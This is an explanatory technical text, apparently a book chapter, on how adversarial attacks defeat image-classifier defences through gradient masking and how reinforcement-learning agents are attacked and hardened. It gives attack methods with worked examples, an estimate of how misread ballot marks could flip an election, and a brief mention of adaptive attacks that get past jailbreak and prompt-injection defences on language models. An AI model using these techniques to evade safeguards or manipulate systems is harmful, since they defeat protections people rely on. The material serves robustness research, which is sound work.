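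Seven of the nine defences relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The table gives the percentage of images each model still classified correctly under these attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10. Where the designers combined their defence with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.

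| Defence | How it works | Images | Limit | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.031 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images whose distances to their neighbours look unusual | CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.031 | 5 |
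| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.031 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image and shifts it within a border | ImageNet | ε = 0.031 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.031 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can make | MNIST | ℓ2 | 55 |
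| Many-step adversarial training | Trains on images perturbed by PGD | CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.031 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on images perturbed with the help of an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.015 | 15 |

Only the last two did not rely on broken gradients. The attacks could not push their accuracy below what their designers had claimed.

### Rounding and the identity

A gradient is shattered if it is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that jumps from one value to another. Thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves these digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

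Rounding has the same effect and is easier to follow. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. An image with two pixels, x = (0.42, 0.58), becomes z = (0.4, 0.6). The classifier computes the score 2z₁ − z₂ and outputs "airplane" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Here the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the output is "airplane".

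If the attacker raises x₁ by 0.001, it still rounds to 0.4. The gradient of the score with respect to x is therefore (0, 0), so FGSM doesn't change the image.

To get around this, the attacker treats the rounding step as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, but only when computing the gradient. Rounding moves a pixel by at most 0.05, so the identity is a fair approximation, and its slope is 1. The gradient is now (2, −1), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. The table shows the results in steps of 0.02.

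| Step | Image | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | airplane |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.60) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | airplane |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | airplane |
| 3 | (0.36, 0.64) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | airplane |
| 4 | (0.34, 0.66) | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.1 | cat |

The score doesn't change during the first three steps, but the attacker still knows which way to change the pixels. The fourth step changes the classifier's answer, and by then neither pixel has changed by more than 0.08.

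Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For a classifier f behind a preprocessing step g that changes images only slightly, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and uses the smooth stand-in only on the backward pass, to compute the gradient. In a real network this makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed entirely against PixelDefend. An attacker who does this is searching for images that fool a model without the defence, and the defence may undo them.

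Thermometer encoding turns one number into ten, so the identity function doesn't suit it. The researchers instead replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp. The designers had reported 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The designers had trained the combined model on perturbations from their own attack, which was too weak to prepare it for this one.

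### Averaging over random choices

Some defences draw new random numbers for every image, so the attacker computes a gradient for a version of the model that probably won't be used on the next run. Athalye and colleagues call these gradients stochastic. For example, random resizing and padding rescales an image 299 pixels wide to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at random inside a frame 331 pixels wide. If the image can sit at any whole-pixel position, there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

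The designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of these versions, and it left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. But an attacker can sample. If t is a random transformation, the attacker wants a perturbation that works on average over t, and the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

This method, Expectation over Transformation, draws a few transformations at every step, averages their gradients and moves the image in that direction.

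Averaging even a few samples makes the sign of the gradient much more reliable. Suppose one pixel's gradient averages 0.01 across the random transformations, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the gradients are normally distributed, a single sample has the right sign 69% of the time. The average of ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.02/√10, or about 0.006, and has the right sign 94% of the time. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only against single-step attacks.

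The attack on random resizing succeeded on every image, making the classifier output the wrong label the researchers had chosen. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so occasional unlucky draws don't explain the result.

### Searching among images the defence leaves alone

The third kind, vanishing and exploding gradients, comes from defences that process an image in a long loop. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies the gradient by a factor on each pass. Over 200 passes, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 200 million times larger.

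Defense-GAN has such a loop. It uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. When an image x arrives, the defence searches by gradient descent for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. This is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation, on the assumption that the generator can't reproduce it.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable. They looked for a z that minimises

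‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer and c sets how much that counts against staying close to x. The resulting image comes from the generator, so a perfect version of the defence would return it unchanged. The attacker needs only the gradient through G, once per step. This search succeeded on every image, with a perturbation about one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier required.

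The real Defense-GAN's search, however, stops short of the best z and shifts even the generator's own images, which was enough to spoil this attack. The researchers went back to a smooth substitute for the search loop, but this fooled the classifier on only 45% of images. So Defense-GAN partly resisted attack because its search was inaccurate, and a better search would have made it more vulnerable.

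PixelDefend also cleans images in a long computation. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy and ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradients would vanish. Treating the cleaning step as the identity on the backward pass cut accuracy to 9%.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without repairing the gradient. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector, which was not intended as a defence, relies on finding an image's nearest neighbours, and following the gradient away from the current neighbours just leads to new ones. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. At ε = 0.015, the classifier was right on only 2% of them, and the detector passed 97% as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

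### Adversarial training with one step and with many

The 2017 post for OpenAI suggested that adversarial training mostly flattens a model. Training on many-step perturbations did well in the 2018 re-examination, but Wiyatno and colleagues still wrote in 2019 that researchers had shown adversarial training to rely on gradient masking. They were right about training on one-step perturbations.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how one-step training goes wrong. The training minimises a network's loss on FGSM-style images made with the network's own current gradient. Two kinds of network can reach the same low training loss. One is robust, so no image within ε of a training image has a high loss. The other has a loss that curves sharply around each training image, so the gradient there points in a poor direction and the one-step attack produces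 weak perturbations.

The table gives the error rates at ε = 16/256 for an existing ImageNet classifier trained on one-step perturbations and for an ordinary network with the same architecture. The one-step attack here is a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Ordinary network (% wrong) | Adversarially trained network (% wrong) |
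|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One step, gradient of a different network | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps, own gradient | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Small random move, then one step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The second network resisted the attack it had trained on almost completely, but perturbations computed from another network did more damage than those computed from its own gradient. A random move of half of ε, followed by a single gradient step, raised the error to 64.8%, because the random move takes the image out of the small bent region. This attack was stronger than two ordinary gradient steps, so a random first step was more effective against this network than a gradient step.

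The network had not become flat, either. Its average gradient size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. So "flattening" describes this kind of masking poorly, though it fits distillation, where the gradient does vanish.

Their remedy was to add perturbed images to the training data, using perturbations made on other, fixed networks so that the network in training couldn't weaken them. This reduced the highest error rate from transferred attacks on the same classifier from 40.8% to about 34%. It did little against white-box attacks that took several steps or began with a random step.

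Mądry and colleagues stayed with the network's own gradient but searched harder. They trained the weights θ to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the limit,

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum runs over all permitted perturbations δ, and PGD searches for it at every training step. A bend in the loss near the original image is little help to the network now, because PGD begins at a random point within ε and recomputes the gradient as it moves.

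On CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the same limit as in the 2018 re-examination. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. It was 64.2% when the seven-step perturbations came from an independently trained copy. Accuracy was therefore lower with more steps, and lower when the attack used the network's own gradient instead of a copy's, as should happen if the gradient is a good guide. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached similar losses almost every time.

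Athalye and colleagues later reduced the model's accuracy to 47%, slightly above the figure Mądry and colleagues had published. This is good evidence that many-step training removed errors, but the model still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. It was also less accurate on unaltered images, getting 87.3% right compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same kind. Its protection on CIFAR-10 applies mainly to the kind of perturbation it trained on.

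Many-step training takes much more computation because every training step includes a whole attack, and in 2018 it was hard to do on ImageNet. Researchers have therefore stayed interested in one-step training. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) added penalties to the training loss that discourage masking, and reported that one-step training then did about as well as many-step training.

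### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed results that should make a researcher suspect gradient masking, because they are impossible or very unlikely when the white-box attack is working properly.

| Result | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | A many-step attack can go wherever a single step can and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. |
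| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and can run the same attack. |
| With no limit on ε, some attacks still fail | The attacker could replace the whole image, so success should reach 100%. |
| A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate | Every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. |
| Random search finds errors where gradient attacks find none | With thousands of inputs a random direction is a very poor guide, so a working gradient should find those errors first. |

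Several of the failed defences had shown signs in their designers' own tests that the attacks were too weak. Adversarial images made on another model cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack cut it only to 80%. An attack on Defense-GAN with no limit on the perturbation succeeded at most 30% of the time. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the attack in that paper must have been too weak.

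The list can't show that a gradient is sound. The digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.3 passed the black-box comparison. But the digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at the same ε had no resistance to PGD. These networks had learned to recognise only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces.

### A surrogate trained around each image

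Athalye and colleagues' countermeasures require the model's weights and a description of the defence. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked several defences without either. Their attacker can submit images and read the logits, but doesn't need to know that the model is defended.

The attacker makes many copies of the images to be altered, adds different amounts of random noise to them, and records the target's logits for every copy. They then train a surrogate to reproduce those logits. The surrogate learns from the noisy copies how the logits change near each image, and it doesn't have to be accurate anywhere else. Finally, the attacker runs Carlini and Wagner's attack on the surrogate and checks each result against the target, enlarging the perturbation if the attack fails and shrinking it if the attack succeeds.

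On an ordinary digit classifier, the noise roughly halved the average ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations, from 3.10 to 1.57. An attacker with the real gradient needed 1.25.

The method fooled a classifier defended by thermometer encoding and adversarial training on all 100 test images when it used four surrogates, and on 96 to 99 of them when it used one. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 2.79, but a perturbation that stays within ε = 0.031 on a CIFAR-10 image can't exceed 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. Many of these images must therefore have broken the limit that the designers had set. The attack shows that a defence without a usable gradient can still be fooled without access to its internals, but only the white-box attack refuted the designers' claim.

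A second defence, random feature nullification, blanks half the pixels at random. Its designers reported that it resisted 71% of adversarial digits at ε = 0.25. Hashemi and colleagues fooled it on 94 of 100 images at the same ε, counting an attack as successful if the classifier was wrong in more than half of 100 runs. When they required more than 90 wrong runs, the number fell to 75.

Defense-GAN was harder to attack because its generator removed most of the noise, leaving the surrogate little to learn from. The surrogate method worked on 12 of 15 images, while a cruder one fooled the defence on all 100 images the researchers tried. For the cruder method, they trained an ordinary classifier on noisy digits without querying the target, then transferred perturbations from it. They still queried the target to check candidate images.

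Training these surrogates took far more queries than the few thousand that were enough for MetaMind. The four surrogates for thermometer encoding used 320,000 noisy images. A service that returned only labels would also have blocked this version of the attack.

### Ballot readers that were too confident

Masking can also appear where nobody has installed a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained six models themselves, since they could not obtain those that voting machines use. Current US guidelines require makers of voting machines to publish how the machines classify marks, so a white-box attack is realistic.

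Standard attacks failed on some of these models. With ResNet-20, a convolutional network trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested. The logits were so large that the computer's arithmetic rounded the gradient to zero, as in defensive distillation, but here the large logits came from ordinary training on an easy task.

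For one marked bubble, the logits were 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank", so the softmax gave "blank" a probability of about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold at full precision, about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer rounded it to zero, which made the gradient zero too. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave "blank" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The computer did not round this to zero, so the gradient remained nonzero.

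The fix was to drop the softmax and attack the difference between the two logits, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy under the same many-step attack with each loss.

| ε | Usual loss, trained with ambiguous marks (%) | Logit difference, trained with ambiguous marks (%) | Usual loss, clear marks only (%) | Logit difference, clear marks only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
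| 4/255 | 16.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 16/255 | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 32/255 | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 92.1 |
| 64/255 | 64.5 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 255/255 | 64.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The columns for the usual loss show two of the warning signs. Accuracy rose as the attacker was allowed to change the image more, and it stayed well above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. Both signs disappeared when the attack used the logit difference instead.

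The two models turned out to be very different once the gradient worked. The one trained with ambiguous marks had no resistance at all, while the one trained only on clear marks was still right 92.1% of the time at ε = 32/255, a change that is easy to see. A masked gradient is therefore not evidence that a model is weak. It means that the test has failed and someone has to run a better one. (The more robust model was not a practical choice, because it misread many ambiguous marks.)

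These results are for digital images. Printing and scanning the ballots removed much of the perturbation, and some of the models then withstood every change too small for a person to notice. But an attacker may not need a high success rate. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that misreading 10% of the blank bubbles could reverse a race with a two-point margin if 12% of voters had left that race blank.

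### How researchers test defences now

Researchers now expect a defence to face an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defence then changes, it needs a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which researchers hold back until the end. They also ask researchers to make claims that others can check, by stating ε, the accuracy and everything the attacker knows.

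Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy against the best attack for each image, rather than the best attack overall. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half the images, but on different halves. Accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but zero if an attacker tries both on each image.

Many evaluations start with standard attacks, which make defences easier to compare. For the table above, Mahmood and colleagues used one of the most common, APGD, a version of PGD by Croce and Hein. APGD failed with the usual loss, which shows why a standard attack isn't enough by itself. Croce and Hein had proposed a loss based on logits to prevent this kind of failure, but it needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to adapt it to a task with two.

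The same approach has spread to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and others, reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make it follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

Athalye and colleagues also object to limiting the attacker's computing time. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is reasonable for a photograph, which an attacker can work on for as long as they like. But slowing the attacker can help an agent that soon moves on to its next observation, unless the attacker prepared the perturbation in advance.

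## Agents trained to resist perturbation

Training on many-step perturbations gave image classifiers some real resistance, so an obvious way to harden an agent is to perturb its observations while it learns. Early attempts went badly, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated one of them in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), attacking half the frames while DQN agents learned four Atari games. The Pong agent scored 10.1 without an attack, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent, and it still lost every point under a ten-step PGD attack. The results were worse on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where an ordinary PPO agent earned a return of about 3,170 but one trained under attack half the time earned 174 with no attacker present.

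One likely reason is that an agent misled by an attacker also collects worse experience to learn from. Zhang and colleagues concluded that methods borrowed from classifiers needed a theory of how an attack affects an agent.

### A decision process with false observations

Theorists usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and the discount factor γ. Zhang and colleagues added B(s), the set of observations that an attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. For an attack with limit ε, B(s) contains every observation within ε of s. They called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step goes as follows:

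1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary ν chooses an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent sees only ν(s) and draws an action from π(· | ν(s)).
4. The environment pays the reward and moves to its next state, starting from s.

The attacks on Atari agents already worked this way, but a formal definition let researchers prove results about them. Zhang and colleagues used an environment with three states and two actions.

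| State | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay, reward 0 | Go to 2, reward 1 |
| 2 | Go to 3, reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| 3 | Go to 2, reward 1 | Go to 1, reward 0 |

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent can earn this from any state by choosing B in state 1 and A in the other two. If the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one, it can show state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent then makes the wrong choice every time and earns nothing.

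An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns 50 from any state, and the adversary can't reduce this because the agent ignores what it sees. An agent that always chooses A is also immune. It earns 100 from states 2 and 3, but nothing from state 1.

An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Here, no policy that looks only at the current observation has this property. To keep earning 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always choose A there. It therefore can never choose B on seeing state 1, because the adversary could show it state 1 when it is actually in state 2 or 3. A defender may have to give up some return in one situation to protect the return in another.

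### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm an adversary can do. The largest loss of value from any state is at most

α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where the maximum runs over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). D is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If the probabilities of two actions move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, D is 0.1. The constant is α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest possible reward.

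This limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, though, an attack can't lower the agent's total discounted reward by more than 100 times the largest reward, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only when D is below about 0.005. The theorem is more useful as a guide to training, because it gives a reason to keep the agent's action probabilities stable for all observations within ε.

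They did this with a regulariser, a penalty added to the ordinary training loss. For a DQN agent that prefers action a* in state s, the penalty is

max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where the inner maximum runs over every permitted observation ŝ and every other action a, and c is a small positive constant. Suppose the agent prefers "up", and on the worst permitted frame "up" has a Q-value of 0.95 and "down" has 1.03. The penalty is 0.08, and training pushes it down. Once "up" leads by at least c on every permitted frame, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect. Ordinary DQN training has no such pressure to keep the best action clearly ahead, which was one explanation for DQN's weakness.

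For PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the penalty measures how far the average action can move. Training needs to find the worst ŝ, and Zhang and colleagues tried two methods. The first was a gradient search. The shift in the action has its minimum, zero, at ŝ = s, so the gradient there is also zero and an ordinary search starting from s would never move. They therefore added random noise to each step. The second method was to compute an upper bound on the penalty for all permitted observations and train the network to lower that bound.

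The table shows average Atari scores with ε = 1/255, or one grey level, under ten-step PGD.

| Game | Ordinary DQN: no attack | Ordinary DQN: PGD | Trained with a search: no attack | Trained with a search: PGD | Trained with bounds: no attack | Trained with bounds: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
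| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

On RoadRunner, the agent trained with bounds scored about 44,600 without an attack and 44,700 with one. Fifty PGD steps did no more damage than ten on any of the four games.

The next table covers PPO agents controlling robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The return under attack is the lowest across five attacks. The hardened agents used a gradient search during training.

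| Robot | ε | Ordinary PPO: no attack | Ordinary PPO: worst attack | Hardened PPO: no attack | Hardened PPO: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

These results depended heavily on the choice of attack. An earlier method, the critic attack, uses the agent's critic to find harmful observations. Under this attack, the hardened Walker2d agent had a return of 5,019, slightly higher than without an attack. PPO's critic estimates how good a state is, so the attack finds an observation that looks like a bad state. But an action that suits the bad state may also work well in the real one.

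Zhang and colleagues designed a better attack, Robust Sarsa, in which the attacker observes the fixed agent and trains a new critic to estimate the value of each action in each state. The attacker also penalises the critic if its estimates change sharply when an action changes slightly, so that its gradient is a more reliable guide. This attack reduced the Walker2d agent's return to 2,606. Without the penalty, the return was 4,777. In both failed attacks, the gradient was unhelpful because of the attacker's choice of critic, not because the defender had hidden anything.

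### An adversary that learns by trial and error

PGD and Robust Sarsa compute each perturbation separately. The strongest attack might instead cause a harmless mistake now because it leads to a harmful one later. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to plan this way.

Once the agent's weights are fixed, an attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker sees state s and chooses an observation ŝ, which serves as its action. The agent responds to ŝ and the environment moves on. The probability that the next state is s′ is

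Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a),

summed over the agent's actions a. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best policy is the strongest possible attack on that agent. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to look for it.

Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train the adversary, a neural network that takes the true state and outputs a perturbation. The attacker clips the perturbation to stay within ε before showing the perturbed state to the agent. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the network to make the perturbations that led to low returns for the agent more likely.

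A learned adversary doesn't need the target agent's gradient, weights, Q-values or action probabilities. An agent can learn Pong by trying actions and seeing what reward follows, without knowing how the emulator's output changes with its input, and the adversary learns to attack its target in the same way. The only gradient it uses is that of its own network with respect to its own weights. But it must see the true state and the reward, and practise on the target for a very long time.

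A small grid world shows that the method works even when the agent has no gradient to hide. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and it looked up the best action for each cell in a table instead of using a neural network. The adversary could make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring cell. The agent reached the goal easily without an adversary, but the learned adversary repeatedly sent it into a trap. The researchers then computed a policy with a small memory, and the attack had almost no effect on it. Such a policy can use earlier observations and actions to judge whether the latest observation is plausible.

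The learned adversary lowered the returns of ordinary PPO agents more than any earlier attack the researchers tried. Ant, a four-legged robot, had a return of 5,687 without an attack, 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under the learned adversary. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the figures were 7,117, 489 and −660. Robust Sarsa mostly made the robots stop moving, while the learned adversary made them go backwards.

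These results took a lot of computing because Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the strongest. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* shows that a defender learns very little about an agent from one failed adversary. It tried 216 settings of the same method on an ordinary Walker2d agent. Most of the adversaries left the agent with a return of 4,000 to 4,500, close to its normal 4,472, and only one setting brought the return down to between 1,000 and 2,000.

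### Planning the mistake and computing the perturbation

A learned adversary has much more difficulty with images. An ordinary Atari agent's observation contains 28,224 numbers, and the adversary must learn by trial and error how to change each one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proposed PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), an attack with two parts. The director learns which mistake the agent should make, and the actor uses the gradient of the agent's network to compute a perturbation that causes it.

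For a DQN agent, the director picks one of the game's actions (at most 18), and the actor runs FGSM or PGD towards that action. Choosing actions instead of pixels does not weaken the attack in principle, because a perturbation can affect a DQN agent's game only by changing its action. If an agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as ε allows. The paper proves that these maximal shifts always include a strongest attack, although the attack's practical version only approximates the calculation.

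Like the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, the director learns from states and rewards, so only the actor needs the target's weights. The paper suggests that an attacker without those weights could run the actor on a surrogate, but does not test this.

The table compares three attacks on ordinary DQN agents. The two learned attacks had the same number of training steps.

| Game | ε | No attack | FGSM | Adversary trained without the target's gradient | PA-AD |
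|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |

The ε for Pong is about a twentieth of one grey level. With perturbations that small, PA-AD made the agent lose every point, while the adversary without a gradient had hardly any effect. Withholding the weights would therefore have hindered this kind of attacker on images, at least with this amount of training. It would have hindered the attacker much less on robots with 11 to 111 inputs. On HalfCheetah, the adversary without the gradient did slightly better than PA-AD, reducing the agent's return to −660 compared with −356.

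Both methods are meant to find the strongest attack, but either may miss it because training can stop at a poor solution. The resulting attack can be much weaker than the strongest one, even on small problems. In mountain car, which has only two inputs, the worst possible return is −200. After the same number of steps, PA-AD reached −199.45 and the adversary without a gradient reached −128.

### One hardened agent under seven attacks

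Hardening may have made the PPO agents robust, or it may only have made their gradients less useful to an attacker. To help distinguish the two, the table lists the average return of the hardened Ant agent from the 2021 experiments, trained with the 2020 regulariser, under increasingly capable attacks. All the attacks stay within ε = 0.15.

| Attack | What guides the perturbation | Return |
|---|---|---|
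| None | | 4,292 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 4,986 |
| Critic attack | The gradient of the agent's critic | 4,805 |
| Maximal action difference | The agent's gradient, to change the current action as much as possible | 4,662 |
| Imitator | The gradient of a surrogate trained on recorded play | 4,079 |
| Robust Sarsa | The agent's gradient and a newly trained critic | 3,412 |
| Learned adversary | Trial and error, without the agent's gradient | 2,511 |
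| PA-AD | A learned plan and the agent's gradient | −1,296 |

The maximal action difference attack is the attack in this list most similar to PGD. Someone who tested only with that attack would have concluded that the agent lost no reward, but PA-AD made the agent run backwards with the same ε.

The hardened agent does not appear to be masking its gradient, even though the table shows one warning sign of masking: an adversary without the agent's gradient did more harm than several attacks that used it. The same order appears for the ordinary PPO agent, which had no defence. The maximal action difference attack left that agent with a reward of 1,759, Robust Sarsa with 268 and the learned adversary with −872. The most damaging attack on the hardened agent also used that agent's own gradient, so the gradient must have been a good guide. The weaker gradient attacks failed because they had the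 wrong objective. A large change in one action need not reduce the agent's reward much, and these attacks did not take later steps into account.

For agents, then, a gradient-free attack that wins should prompt two checks. The gradient may be unreliable, or the gradient attack may have a poor objective. (The term "mask" can also mislead here. A 2025 attack called "adaptive gradient-masked" uses its mask to choose which input dimensions to perturb, and the name does not refer to a defence.)

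The regulariser did improve the Ant agent's return under PA-AD, by about 1,300 from the ordinary agent's −2,580. But the improvement looked more than twice as large under the maximal action difference attack.

A weak attack can make a harmful defence look good. Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent against the critic attack, following *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* from 2017. Under that attack, the trained agent's return was 2,681, compared with 1,464 for an ordinary agent. But the training had made the agent easier for the learned adversary to defeat, with a return of 291 compared with the ordinary agent's 636.

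### Training against a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also used their adversary for defence. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), alternates between a round of training the agent against a fixed adversary and a round of training the adversary against a fixed agent. The agent therefore faces an attack that plans ahead and has adapted to its latest policy, whereas earlier adversarial training used simple gradient attacks.

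The grid world suggested that memory would help, so they also trained agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Memory alone helped little, since an ordinary Ant agent with an LSTM still fell to −513. They then combined the LSTM, the learned adversary and a version of the 2020 regulariser. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness, because training results vary a lot between runs.

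The contribution of each part is less clear than the final scores. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA with an ordinary network outperforms the 2020 regulariser on Hopper and Walker2d, but their results show lower returns under the worst attack on both robots (976 compared with 1,076 on Hopper, and 2,213 compared with 2,908 on Walker2d). ATLA with an LSTM did beat the regulariser on both. On Ant, which has many more inputs, it reached only 716, and adding the regulariser raised that to 3,765. They interpret this as a sign that agents have two separate weaknesses. The network can respond wrongly to a slightly altered observation, which the regulariser addresses. The policy can also be one that fails badly after a small error in the observation, which training with the adversary addresses.

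*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* replaced the adversary in this procedure with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. PA-AD needs the agent's weights, but this is no drawback in training because the defender always has them. The table shows returns on Ant, with the combined version of ATLA.

| Agent | No attack | Maximal action difference | Learned adversary without the gradient | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
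| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-ATLA kept more than half of its normal return under every attack in the table and lost only 4% without an attack. However, it trained against the same kind of attack as the one in the last column. ATLA had looked nearly as good until a stronger attack cut its return from 3,765 to 220, and a new attack could do the same to PA-ATLA. Both learned attacks are adaptive, because the attacker trains a new adversary against each finished agent. Even so, the lowest return found so far is only an upper bound on the true worst-case return.

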